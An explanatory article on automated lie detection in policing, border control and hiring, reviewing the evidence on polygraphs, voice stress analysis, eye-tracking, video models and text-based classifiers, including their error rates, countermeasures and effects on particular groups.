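# Automated lie detection in policing, borders and hiring, and what it shows about regulating AI that infers mental states

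## What is automated lie detection?

Automated lie detection is the use of software to judge whether a person is lying. The software analyses the person's words, or measurements of their body, face, voice or eyes, and gives a verdict or a score. Its ancestor is the polygraph, which records breathing, blood pressure, heart rate and skin conductivity while an examiner asks questions. Newer systems use cameras, microphones and statistical models in place of the wired sensors, and sometimes in place of the examiner. Border agencies have tried them on travellers, and researchers have tried them on job applicants. The makers of both polygraphs and newer systems infer lying from what their devices record, since no device records a lie directly.

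### Deception, error and nerves

Deception is a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is false. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 25 years of research on detectors that work from words, starts from a similar definition. Whether someone is lying therefore depends on what they believe. A traveller who misreads her booking and names the wrong hotel has made a false statement but has not lied. A person can also lie by saying something that turns out to be true. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) takes from a Jean-Paul Sartre story, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be false, but the comrade happens to be there.

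People can also deceive without lying. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she answers that he has been ill for two weeks. That is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Checking her answer against the facts would find no error. Many philosophers hold that Mary has deceived John only if he ends up with a false belief. Lie detection researchers also count failed attempts as deception, because a detector has to identify the liar whether or not anyone believes him.

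Nervousness is also different from deception. Many truthful people are nervous, and many liars are not. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) argues that people see their own everyday lies as practical necessities and tell them with little anxiety, guilt or shame. Deception is a relation between what someone believes and what she wants another person to believe, and no sensor registers that relation. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) points out that deception is what statisticians call a latent variable, something an observer can only infer.

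### From signal to decision

Automated lie detection goes from a measured signal to an inner state such as arousal, fear or mental effort, then to a verdict of deception, and finally to a decision about a person. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, lists what must be true for the polygraph to work. Lying must cause a distinct psychological state. That state must produce particular bodily reactions, the instrument must measure those reactions, and the scoring must isolate the part of them caused by deception. Factors unrelated to deception must not interfere at any of these steps.

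Using cameras and microphones does not shorten this list. Nunamaker, Derrick and colleagues, who developed an interviewing kiosk, describe it in *Embodied conversational agent-based kiosk for automated interviewing* as detecting changes in arousal, behaviour and cognitive effort. That is a claim about a person's inner state, not yet about lying. The idea that lying shows through arousal, emotion, mental effort and attempts at self-control comes from a 1981 theory. Markowitz and Levine (2026) write in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* that researchers have largely abandoned this theory because most of the cues it predicts turned out to be faint and unreliable.

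Suppose a traveller with nothing to hide has hurried from a late bus and is afraid of missing her connection. Border officers kept her for an hour on her last trip. A kiosk plays the question "Are you carrying any weapons with you?" and she truthfully answers no.

The measurement itself can mislead. Software in iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded border-control project, took 38 features from travellers' faces, including reddening and increased blinking. But a traveller may be red from running, or the light in the hall may have changed.

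Even a reliable signal does not identify the mental state behind it. The National Research Council found that polygraph readings may accompany stress, fear, guilt, anger, excitement or anxiety about detection. It compared the problem to "white-coat hypertension", the rise in blood pressure that a medical examination seems to cause.

Suppose the traveller really is afraid, because she thinks the officers will not believe her. A smuggler would be afraid too, of being caught. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others presume guilty, may react as examiners expect liars to react. This is the weakest step in the chain, and developers have tried to address it. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants* describes a trial at Nogales, Arizona, in which Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues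 compared each applicant only with that applicant's own normal behaviour, so that general nervousness would not raise a flag. This comparison discounts nerves that stay level through the interview, but not sudden fear at one question, such as the weapons question, where the traveller has most to lose if nobody believes her. The trial did not show whether the flags were accurate, which the team left to later studies.

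Finally, an officer sees a flag beside the weapons question and decides what to do. A mistaken flag delays the traveler a few minutes if he only searches her bag, but she may lose her trip if he treats the flag as a finding that she lied. A search can't check some answers, such as whether she means to go home when her visa expires. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test when a better test follows it, but the National Research Council observed that the polygraph has no such second test.

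The chain can fail in the other direction as well, when a calm or well-prepared liar produces no unusual signal at all.

### The kinds of system

In a polygraph test, the examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the matter under investigation with their reactions to other questions, such as "Have you ever violated a minor traffic law?" Stronger reactions to the questions about that matter suggest deception. An examiner or a computer can score the chart of these reactions, but the test is automated lie detection only when a computer scores it. Voice stress analysis software treats features of the voice, such as tremor or pitch, as signs of stress or deception.

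Eye-tracking systems record where a person looks, and some also measure how far the pupils widen. In a 2017 experiment in Ottawa, 82 volunteers went through a mock customs interview, half of them carrying a package of pretend drugs. Those with the package tended to avoid looking at a picture of drugs on the screen, according to San Diego State University's *Lie-detecting Kiosk Can Catch Deceptive Travelers* (2018). Facial analysis tracks face and head movements on video. It is often used to detect micro-expressions, facial movements lasting less than half a second that, on one theory, reveal a concealed emotion.

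Text analysis uses only a written or transcribed statement, assessing features such as how much detail the speaker gives and whether anyone could check it. Brain-based methods look for traces of deception in brain scans (functional magnetic resonance imaging) or in electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography). Contactless sensing takes bodily readings from a distance. For example, the US Department of Homeland Security tested a programme called FAST, which, according to Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*, would screen travellers by pulse, skin temperature, breathing, facial expression, movement and pupil size.

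Finally, some systems combine several sensors with a computer-animated interviewer on a screen. The best-known is AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real Time), the kiosk used in the Ottawa and Nogales trials. Its co-developer Aaron Elkins told San Diego State University that "there is no Pinocchio's nose" and that a system therefore has to combine many measurements. The Nogales version, which the team built in a hurry, analysed only the voice. Combining sensors should help with the first stage of the chain, since several sensors can measure arousal more reliably than one. But if fear of being disbelieved is driving all the readings, the combined score will measure that fear better without getting better at detecting lies.

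### How developers build and test a detector

Older methods relied on rules that experts wrote. Most recent detectors use machine learning, in which a program adjusts a statistical model until its outputs match a set of examples. Developers first collect statements and label each one true or deceptive. They then turn each statement into numbers called features, such as word counts, the pitch of the voice or the position of the eyelids. Next, they train a model to predict the labels from the features. Finally, they test the model, ideally on people whose data was not used in training.

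iBorderCtrl's detector shows what this looks like in practice. As Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik reconstruct it from public documents, 32 participants played either a truthful or a deceptive traveller in a laboratory. The deceptive ones received false identities and packed a forbidden item, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. Everyone answered 13 questions on camera. The developers cut the video into one-second pieces and described each by the 38 features, which gave them 86,586 rows of data for a neural network, a type of model with many adjustable connections. To score an answer, the software averaged the network's outputs over the pieces. The row count sounds large, but the rows came from 32 people, and pieces of the same face a second apart are much alike. A flexible enough network can even memorise labels that someone has assigned at random, so a good fit to the training data proves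 very little.

The model can go straight from blinks to a verdict without first inferring fear or effort. This still works only if liars and truth-tellers differ in some regular way, and if that difference persists outside the laboratory. The psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer note in the University of Würzburg's *Warning from the Scientific Community* (2024) that decades of research have found no cue, or combination of cues, unique to deception.

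The test depends on ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied. A mock smuggling exercise supplies it, because the experimenters know who has the soap powder. Other studies have weaker ground truth. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (Suen, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trained software on real video interviews with 121 applicants in Taiwan, who afterwards filled in a questionnaire about how much they had embellished or invented. The model therefore learned to predict what applicants admit to, and an applicant who lied both in the interview and on the form was recorded as honest. Other researchers use court verdicts or the impressions of human raters as ground truth. Of the 289 reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed, 36 used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify.

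When testers know who lied, they can measure a detector's sensitivity, which is the share of liars it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of truthful people it clears. A truthful person it flags is a false positive. iBorderCtrl's developers reported 73.66% accuracy on deception and 75.55% on truthfulness, which correspond to sensitivity and specificity. Developers can trade one for the other by changing the score at which the software flags someone. A lower threshold flags more liars but also more truthful people.

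The base rate is the share of liars among the people tested. Experimenters usually set it at about half. The National Research Council presumed that the proportion of spies among staff at US nuclear laboratories is extremely low. If a detector had the same sensitivity and specificity in both settings, a much larger share of the people it flagged would be truthful at the nuclear laboratories than in the experiments.

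### The human benchmark

Developers usually present their systems as an improvement on people, who on average can tell lies from truths 54% of the time without special aids or training. That figure comes from Bond and DePaulo, who pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. Guessing would give 50%. The judges recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, largely because people tend to believe what they hear. Judges who saw silent video did worst, at 50.5%, while those who only listened scored 53%. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported on a later analysis by the same two researchers, in which individual scores clustered near the average and experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

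So software has a low human standard to beat, and it is lowest for judgments based on the face, which much of the new software uses. Developers see this as an opportunity. Suen and colleagues argue that the useful facial cues are too quick and subtle for the human eye, but that a camera could catch them. People would also judge faces poorly if the face held few useful cues.

The 54% figure also comes from a rather artificial task, in which a stranger judges a short statement without being able to check anything. Markowitz and Levine name evidence and confessions as the two best ways of detecting deception, and such experiments allow neither. (Language models judging written statements under the same limits averaged about 54.5% in their study.) A border officer who can search a database and open a suitcase has better means of detecting lies than the people in these experiments, so a machine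 that scores above 54% isn't necessarily more accurate than the officer.

### Why governments and employers want a machine

Automated lie detection appeals to buyers because people are poor at spotting lies and because it could save labour. At Nogales, each officer managed eight to ten interviews a day for a fast-lane travel permit, and Nunamaker and colleagues proposed the kiosk as a way to reduce the backlog. The iBorderCtrl summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results, lists lower workload and fewer "subjective errors by human agents" among the project's aims. "It's a machine, so it doesn't have a bias," AVATAR researcher Doug Derrick said in the Daily Wildcat's *Border liars beware*. Employers who screen candidates by recorded video already have the footage, and their interviewers seldom spot faking. The products also match what buyers already believe, since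 people everywhere think that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous (Levine, 2018). This appeal makes lie detection a demanding test for rules on software that infers what people feel or intend. The EU's AI Act has a separate legal category for this field. A person flagged as lying cannot point to her own intention to prove the machine wrong, and the agency that flagged her may never learn the truth. Errors can therefore go unnoticed for years while a system becomes routine. In the University of Würzburg statement, Suchotzki and Gamer cite the polygraph as proof of how hard such methods are to remove once in use.

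## Do bodies, faces and voices reveal lies?

Bodily signals carry some information about lying, but how much depends on the signal and on how researchers test it. Polygraph examiners who ask about a known incident do much better than chance. Voice stress analysis did about as well as chance when tested in a jail. Video models that score well on one set of recordings lose accuracy on another.

### The polygraph

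Suppose money is missing from a shop and the police suspect an assistant. In the comparison question test, the most common polygraph test worldwide, an examiner fits her with sensors and asks two kinds of question, usually three of each. The relevant questions are about the theft, such as "Did you take the money?" The comparison questions are about vaguer misdeeds, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" Examiners design these so that everyone lies, or at least feels unsure of being truthful, according to *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021). A guilty assistant should react more strongly to the relevant questions, and an innocent one to the comparison questions, because those are the only ones she lied or felt unsure about. The examiner scores the differences and reports the result as truthful, deceptive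 or inconclusive.

The reasoning about the innocent assistant is shaky, because she knows which question could lose her the job and may react to it more strongly than to a small lie about her past. The National Research Council called the theory behind the polygraph "quite weak" and found no serious attempt to check that the test measures what its users think it measures.

The National Research Council nevertheless concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lying from truth-telling at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", provided that the people tested have no training in beating the machine. It summarised each study with an accuracy index, which is the chance that a randomly chosen liar gets a more deceptive score than a randomly chosen truth-teller. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1. The median was 0.86, and the middle half of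 the studies fell between 0.81 and 0.91. An index of 0.86 does not mean that examiners classify 86% of people correctly. The Council thought accuracy was almost certainly lower in staff screening, where the examiner has no known incident to ask about and must use generic questions.

The National Research Council also believed the published figures were too high. In laboratory studies, volunteers who commit a mock crime have little to lose. In studies of real cases, researchers seldom have a clear and independent measure of who lied. Suppose such a study relies on confessions to identify liars, and the polygraph is no better than a coin toss. Of 100 guilty suspects, 50 fail the test. The examiner presses those 50, and 20 confess. Nobody presses the 50 who passed, and none confess. The study counts only the 20 who confessed as liars, so the polygraph appears to have caught every liar.

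The polygraph's defenders reply that the evidence has grown since 2003 and favours the test. Honts and colleagues pooled 138 datasets and found a sensitivity of about 88% and a specificity of about 84%, although they called these figures suspect because the studies used different scoring rules. In 11 studies near the middle of the range, examiners reached the right verdict 86% of the time, excluding inconclusive results. Those results went to 18% of innocent people and 10% of guilty ones. Handler, one of the three authors, works for Converus, which sells an eye-tracking lie detector.

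Honts and colleagues also found higher accuracy in real cases than in experiments, and concluded that real stakes make the test work better. But the confession problem would produce the same pattern, and pooling more studies does not remove a bias they share. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know who lied. On a scale where 1 is perfect, accuracy was 0.61 in experiments that gave volunteers no incentive and 0.66 in those that did, a difference small enough to be chance. This gives little support to the idea that stakes explain the better results in real cases. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the previous 15 years of research and concluded that its quality had barely changed and that the test's error rate remained unknown.

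Using software instead of an examiner to score the chart has not removed these difficulties. Software could in theory use more of the information in the chart, but the National Research Council found that neither research nor practice had shown it to be more accurate.

### Behaviour and facial expressions

On average, liars behave slightly differently from truth-tellers. The psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues found in a 2003 meta-analysis, summarised in *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025), that liars sound more tense and less involved. Liars also press their lips together and raise their chins more often, and smile less genuinely. Some of these differences are larger when the liar has more reason to succeed.

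An average difference between liars and truthful people can be real and still be of little use for judging one person. Suppose that 30% of liars press their lips together during an answer, and so do 25% of truthful people. An officer who flags every traveller who does this will miss 70% of the liars. Even if half of all travellers lie, nearly half of those he flags will be truthful.

The psychologist Paul Ekman holds that when people try to hide an emotion, it shows for a fraction of a second as an involuntary facial movement, called a micro-expression. On this theory, a trained observer or a fast enough camera could detect the hidden emotion. In *Digital deception detection doesn't work*, an opinion piece in The Skeptic, Richard Glover argues that there is no compelling evidence for Ekman's account and that training people to spot micro-expressions does not work either. Between 2007 and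 2013, the US Transportation Security Administration spent about $900 million on a programme that taught airport staff 94 signs of a possible terrorist, including micro-expressions. Critics objected that the agency had put the programme into use without showing scientifically that it could work.

Even if Ekman is right that micro-expressions reveal hidden emotions, they would not show that a person is lying, because truthful people also hide emotions, such as irritation at a rude question.

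In late September 2026, the US Defense Department's agency for vetting security clearances told the journalist Aliya Sternstein that its research on modernising the polygraph did not involve micro-expression analysis, coding of facial movements or voice analysis. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* that the agency had earlier described work on tools that analyse faces and voices. The agency said it would keep watching how the technology develops.

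### The voice

Makers of voice stress analysis software say that the strain of concealing something causes tiny tremors in the voice, and that their products can measure them. When the software did poorly in early laboratory tests, some researchers objected that volunteers with nothing to lose feel no stress, so there was none for it to detect.

Kelly Damphousse and colleagues designed a study to meet that objection, described in the National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008). They asked 319 men in the Oklahoma County jail, all arrested within the previous day, about their recent use of five drugs. One of two products, the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA) or Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), analysed the answers. Each man then gave a urine sample, which showed whether he had told the truth. Both manufacturers approved the questions, and their certified examiners interpreted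 the output alongside the researchers.

On average, the two products flagged 15% of the lies and 8.5% of the truthful answers. CVSA flagged 8% of the lies and 10% of the truthful answers, so its flags were no sign of lying. LVA did better, flagging 21% of the lies and 5% of the truthful answers, but it still missed about four in five lies. Only 14% of the men lied, about 45 people across both products, so LVA's advantage rests on few cases. The researchers put overall accuracy at about 50%. Experts and novices reading the same output also did not agree well. *Voice Stress Analysis in a Jail Setting*, the full report of the study, gives correlations between their readings of 0.11 to 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

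The software did seem to make the men more honest. With voice analysis, 14% lied about their drug use, compared with 40% of arrestees in an earlier survey at the same jail without it. The earlier survey was longer and questioned different men, but the gap is large. People are more honest if they believe a machine will catch them, whether or not it works, which researchers call the bogus pipeline effect. The National Research Council found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a real polygraph than with an inert box they believe is one.

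In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, the Swedish phoneticians Eriksson and Lacerda (2007) examined the claims behind two types of voice detector, including the LVA method sold by the Israeli company Nemesysco. They found no scientific support for the detectors' principles, and concluded from earlier tests that the machines perform at chance level. Language Log's *Industrial bullshitters censor linguists* quotes their statement that any qualified speech scientist could see "at a glance" that LVA's methods had no scientific validity.

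Nemesysco and its founder, Amir Liberman, complained to the journal's publisher that the article was defamatory and inaccurate, and that nobody had asked them for comment. In December 2008 the publisher took the article off its website and agreed to print a letter from the company. Nemesysco also threatened to sue the two authors if they wrote on the subject again, according to the German science news service idw. The publisher conceded that it should have invited the company's comments, but did not say in its notice that the article's conclusions were wrong. A later test used LVA during police questioning, and Discover's *More bad news for voice lie detection* presented the results as further evidence against the method.

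### The eyes

Developers have used eye-tracking in two different tests, one for the mental effort of lying and the other for signs that a person recognises something only the culprit should know.

EyeDetect, sold by Converus, is based on the theory that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A camera records a person's pupil size and reading behaviour while they read and answer statements on a screen. The method comes from the University of Utah, where Cook, Hacker and colleagues tested it as an alternative for security screening (*Lyin’ Eyes*). One of those colleagues, John Kircher, co-created EyeDetect and became Converus's chief scientist. Kircher and Raskin (2016) reported further tests in *Laboratory and Field Research on the Ocular-motor Deception Test* and disclosed that they both had financial interests in Converus.

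Converus says EyeDetect is 86% accurate, based on several laboratory and field studies. But according to ANZ Bluenotes' *An eye for a lie*, a book chapter by Kircher reported results that varied between studies, with accuracy as low as 50% for guilty people. Kircher reported the bad results along with the good despite his financial stake in the product, but a buyer would still want to see tests by people with nothing to gain from its sale.

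The concealed information test has a better theoretical basis because it tests whether a suspect recognises details of the crime, not whether they are lying. If a thief stole a gold ring, the examiner shows the suspect a picture of a gold ring among pictures of earrings, a brooch and other jewellery. The thief recognises the ring and should react to it, while an innocent person has no reason to react to it more than to the other items. Examiners in Japan run about 5,000 such tests a year, using the polygraph's sensors. The test works only when the police know details that the public does not, and Honts and colleagues object that real cases rarely meet that condition.

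Two studies from 2026 used eye-tracking for this test and reached opposite results. Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, tested 39 people in Kraków, 20 of whom had carried out a mock theft of exam questions. Everyone took the test twice, once with an eye-tracker and once with a polygraph. A machine-learning model classified 37 of the 39 correctly from their eye movements (94.9%). The polygraph examiner reached no conclusion about five people and was right about 30 of the other 34 (88.2%). One of the four authors works at the headquarters of the Polish Border Guard.

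*Looking to Deceive* (Milosavljević, Panjevac and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Belgrade with three groups of 25 students. One group stole an envelope of cheques from a professor's office and then tried to hide it. Another read a newspaper article with all the details of the theft, and had nothing to hide. The last group knew only that a theft had taken place. All the students looked at sets of four pictures, some of which included an object from the crime. Models based on where the students looked easily distinguished those who had read the details from those who had not, but could not distinguish the thieves from the students who knew only that there had been a theft. The thieves had controlled where they looked, although nobody had taught them how.

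The Kraków thieves had also tried to hide what they knew, without instructions, and the software caught nearly all of them. Avoiding a picture can give someone away, as with the volunteers at the Ottawa kiosk who looked away from the picture of drugs. Perhaps the Kraków model detected this avoidance, while the Belgrade thieves managed to look natural. With such small groups, the difference may also come from the pictures or the measurements used. Until someone explains it, a police force can infer little from the 94.9% about how well the software would work on its own suspects. The Belgrade study also shows a danger for innocent people, because a suspect who had only read about the crime in detail would look as if she recognised it.

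### Video models on unfamiliar people

Most new research trains models on video and sound together, in the hope that they will find patterns no theory predicts. Researchers use a few public collections of clips, and *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. In one laboratory collection, volunteers describe people they know, sometimes presenting someone they dislike as a friend. In a second, volunteers describe pictures and choose when to lie. Others come from television, including a game on Jimmy Fallon's talk show and a British comedy panel show.

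One collection contains 121 clips of defendants and witnesses in court, where the stakes are real. However, its labels for who lied come from trial outcomes such as guilty verdicts and exonerations. If a jury wrongly convicted a defendant who told the truth, a model trained on these clips may learn to treat his behaviour as a sign of lying.

A model's usefulness to police or border agencies depends on how it performs on people and situations that were not in its training data. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepGPT*, measured this by training a model on some datasets and testing it on another.

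| Clips used for the test | Accuracy after training on the same collection | Accuracy after training only on other collections |
|---|---|---|
| British panel show | 73% | 63% |
| Laboratory, describing pictures | 63% | 60% |
| Laboratory, describing acquaintances | 61% | 57% |

The model averaged 60% on collections it was not trained on, compared with about 54% for two earlier systems. This is an improvement, but it is still close to the roughly 50% that guessing would give on these clips.

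Public competitions have produced similar numbers. In 2025, 21 teams entered a contest to build models that work on new datasets, and the best reached 62.4%, Lin and colleagues report. The 2026 winner reached 71.4% with software that turned measurements of the face into written descriptions and passed them to a large language model. Zhu and colleagues give the next two teams' accuracy as about 57%, with very low scores on a second measure that rewards models for catching lies without raising false alarms. The second-placed team's figures imply that its model correctly flagged lies in only about 2% of all the clips, so it seems to have reached 57% mainly by calling people truthful.

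Accuracy figures can mislead in the other direction too. Huang and colleagues also built a collection of clips from *To Tell the Truth*, a game show in which two impostors and one honest contestant all claim the same profession. Their model averaged 62.6% accuracy when trained and tested on clips from the same country. But because two-thirds of the contestants are impostors, a program that labeled every contestant a liar would score 66.7%. That program would be useless because it would never clear anybody, so sensitivity and specificity matter more than accuracy alone.

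Their model also writes a short report with each verdict, listing visual and audible cues and explaining why they point to a lie or to the truth. They argue that investigators need such evidence to check the model's judgments. A written reason can help a reviewer notice an obvious mistake, such as a smile that is not in the video, but it can't show that a smile had anything to do with lying. At 60% accuracy, four reports in ten would give reasons for the wrong verdict, and an investigator might find those reasons more convincing than a score alone.

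General-purpose AI models can judge such material without special training. On video alone, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 66% on the panel show but only 54% to 57% on the laboratory clips. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) ran 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was told to judge people while playing various characters. The experiments used more than 19,000 of these simulated judges (Michigan State University, 2025). Their accuracy was highest, at 57.7%, on people describing their feelings about friends, where they judged most statements to be true. In interrogations about cheating, they judged more than three-quarters of the people to be cheats. In interviews where human judges score above 70%, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic, because it labelled so many truthful people as liars.

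Both models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Newer models may well do better, especially where they can check what a person says against other facts. But they are limited by the information in the recording when they judge only faces and voices.

### Beating the detector

Countermeasures are anything a person does on purpose to change the result. In a comparison question test, a guilty person can make her reaction to questions about the crime look mild by reacting more strongly to the comparison questions, for instance by doing hard sums in her head. The National Research Council concluded that people can deliberately alter every signal the polygraph records, and that they may be able to learn to do so successfully. It could not establish whether examiners would notice.

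The same trick weakens the concealed information test. People who know about the crime can use hidden physical or mental effort to make themselves react to the neutral pictures too. Milosavljević and colleagues note that early versions based on brain activity were also vulnerable, and the thieves in their own study could beat the test just by controlling where they looked.

Countermeasures are worse for a security service than an ordinary loss of accuracy, because a trained spy has the motive and the means to practise them, while an honest employee is unlikely to prepare. Laboratory tests on ordinary volunteers therefore give a poor estimate of how many spies a detector would catch. The National Research Council could not determine whether innocent people can use countermeasures to improve their chances of passing.

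### People whom detectors may misread

Detectors make mistakes with everyone, but some people are more likely than others to produce the signals that developers associate with lying. The National Research Council found no basis for confidence that the polygraph is equally accurate across personality types, social groups, and psychological or medical conditions.

Anxious people are the clearest case because, as the National Research Council observed, worry about the test changes the readings. Comparing a person only with her own normal state, as the team at Nogales did, may not protect people with trauma. An asylum seeker who truthfully describes an assault may react sharply to that one question, as a liar would.

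For people with some disabilities and neurological differences, the problem is likely to be the comparison with other people. An autistic man who rarely makes eye contact, or a woman whose face is partly paralysed after a stroke, may look much the same whether lying or telling the truth. A detector that compares each of them with their own earlier answers could allow for this. A video model trained on other people's faces could mistake the difference for a sign of deception, and training data recorded from students or television guests may contain few examples that would correct the error.

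Skin colour can affect the measurement itself. Some systems estimate heart rate without contact by detecting slight changes in facial colour as blood flows. Zhu and colleagues list differences in skin tone, lighting, movement and type of camera among the conditions that sharply reduce the accuracy of most such methods.

Culture also matters, but the evidence is thinner. When Huang and colleagues trained their model on one country's version of the game show and tested it on another's, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 57.7% on average. The American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions follow the same format, so differences in how people behave may explain part of the drop. But there were only 66 Vietnamese and 51 Bulgarian clips, and the model trained on American contestants did slightly better on the Bulgarians than the one trained on Bulgarians. An agency using a detector on travellers from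 dozens of countries would need far more data to know which groups it misjudges.

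## How well can software detect lies from words?

Software that judges only a person's words is right about 74% of the time in published tests where guessing would score 50%. That is better than most video models and better than people, who are right 54% of the time. But few researchers have tested such software on lies they could verify, and it is usually less accurate on unfamiliar statements. Spanish police have used one such tool, VeriPol, on robbery reports. The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition largely don't cover text-only software, because they apply to systems that use biometric data.

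### From a sentence to a score

A woman tells the police, "On Saturday I took the early train to Leeds and had lunch with my sister Anna." Software first has to turn her sentence into numbers.

The oldest method is to count words. Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a widely used program, has a dictionary for each of 92 categories, such as emotional tone, and calculates what share of a text falls into each (Kleinberg, van der Toolen and colleagues, 2018, *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*). "I" and "my" are two of the woman's 16 words, so she scores 12.5% for first-person pronouns. Other software picks out named entities, such as people, places and dates. She mentions three: Saturday, Leeds and Anna. Researchers count these things because some theories predict that liars say "I" less, to distance themselves from the lie, and avoid details that someone could check.

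A classifier then combines the numbers, in the simplest case by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. A real program would learn its weights in training. With invented weights, it might start at −1.2 and add 0.4 for each named entity and 0.04 for each percentage point of first-person pronouns. The woman's total is −1.2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.5. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), converts this into a 62% probability that she is telling the truth. That is above 50%, so the verdict is "truthful".

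Later methods don't use hand-picked categories. Some count every word separately, so "Leeds" and "train" each get their own weight. Others use embeddings, which are long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The embedding of "I went to York by rail" would be close to that of the woman's sentence. Language models such as BERT, trained on huge amounts of text, produce embeddings that also reflect context. Developers can fine-tune such a model by continuing its training on statements labelled true or deceptive. With a large language model, they can skip this step and ask it whether the speaker is lying.

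Even the most sophisticated method can analyze only the words. If the woman took that trip a week earlier and is using it to hide where she was last Saturday, her sentence and her score would be the same as if she were telling the truth.

### What 25 years of tests add up to

In their 2026 review, Loconte and colleagues found 289 reports describing 6,136 models. They could pool the results of 3,653 models, tested on 97 datasets. Average accuracy, adjusted to equal numbers of truths and lies, was 74.4%, with a margin of error of about three points.

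The results behind that average vary widely, and almost none of the variation is due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one product. Models also did poorly on lopsided data. When nine in ten statements were of the same kind, they averaged 83.6% accuracy, while a program that always gave the more common answer would have scored 90%.

The review also estimates how accuracy changes with the data and methods, holding other factors constant. These estimates are higher than 74.4%, so the differences within each row are more informative than the accuracy figures themselves.

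| What differed | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Offline experiments / online experiments | 62.0% / 80.5% |
| Simpler statistical models / fine-tuned language models such as BERT / large language models | 79.9% / 83.4% / 78.7% |
| Tested on the same dataset / on a different dataset | 81.1% / 76.4% |
| Labels fully verifiable / set by the experimenter's instructions / inferred, for example from verdicts | 82.2% / 87.9% / 77.0% |

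The largest gap is between offline and online experiments. Loconte and colleagues suggest that online studies do better because they collect more statements to train on. A police interview is more like an offline experiment, where researchers usually deal with people in person, so the offline figure of 62% may be more relevant to police. That figure is uncertain, with a plausible range of 45% to 76%.

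Only 23.96% of the models were tested on a separate dataset. The average loss was 4.7 points, but it can be much larger when the kind of lie changes. In *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, Loconte, Russo and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned FLAN-T5, a language model, on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It reached 79.3% accuracy on new examples of all three. When they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to between 49% and 56%.

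One reason is that the same cue can indicate truth in one kind of statement and lying in another. In that study, concrete words were more common in truthful statements about plans but less common in truthful statements of opinion. *Truth or lie* (Sarzynska-Wawer, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) also found that false statements were more concrete than truthful ones, although a common theory predicts the reverse. A classifier trained on plans would learn to treat concrete words as a sign of truth, which would mislead it when it judged opinions.

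Verbal cues to lying can also vary with culture and language. In its survey of earlier research, *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) reports that liars use "I" less in individualistic cultures and more in collectivistic ones. People speaking a second language tend to give simpler, less detailed accounts, which resemble lies even when they are true. This is a serious problem for any agency that interviews foreigners. In the 2026 review, 82% of the reports used only English.

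### Why newer models have not raised accuracy

Language technology improved greatly over those 25 years, but lie detection gained little from it. Switching from hand-picked features to embeddings added 1.5 points. Fine-tuned language models such as BERT did 3.5 points better than simpler statistical models, while large language models did 1.2 points worse. Loconte and colleagues think the large models may have done worse because most researchers only prompted them instead of training them for the task.

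Another possibility is that the words often do not contain enough information to reveal a lie, in which case better software would not help. Markowitz and Levine had four large language models judge 700 statements using seven theories of deception. Depending on the theory, the models judged from 32% to 88% of the statements true, but accuracy stayed between 51% and 59%. They judged most statements false when given the theory that liars avoid checkable details, and nearly all true when given the theory that most communication is honest. The theories changed how often the models judged statements true but did not help them tell lies from truths. Stronger models have been released since, so these results do not settle what the best ones can do.

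Velutharambath and colleagues tried to isolate deception from other differences between texts. In the main version of their experiment, volunteers in Germany and Britain chose a statement they strongly believed, such as that camels store fat in their humps. Each then wrote one argument for it and one against it, with the promise of a bonus for being convincing. The researchers counted the argument against the writer's belief as deceptive, whether or not the belief was true. None of the word cues they tested had a statistically significant link with deception in either language. Every type of model did about as well as guessing, although fine-tuned models had performed well on an older collection of opinions. Larger models did not do notably better.

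The large language models also tended to confuse accuracy with honesty. One volunteer believed that camels' humps hold water, so wrote in the deceptive argument that they hold fat. A model classified the volunteer as truthful because the information was correct.

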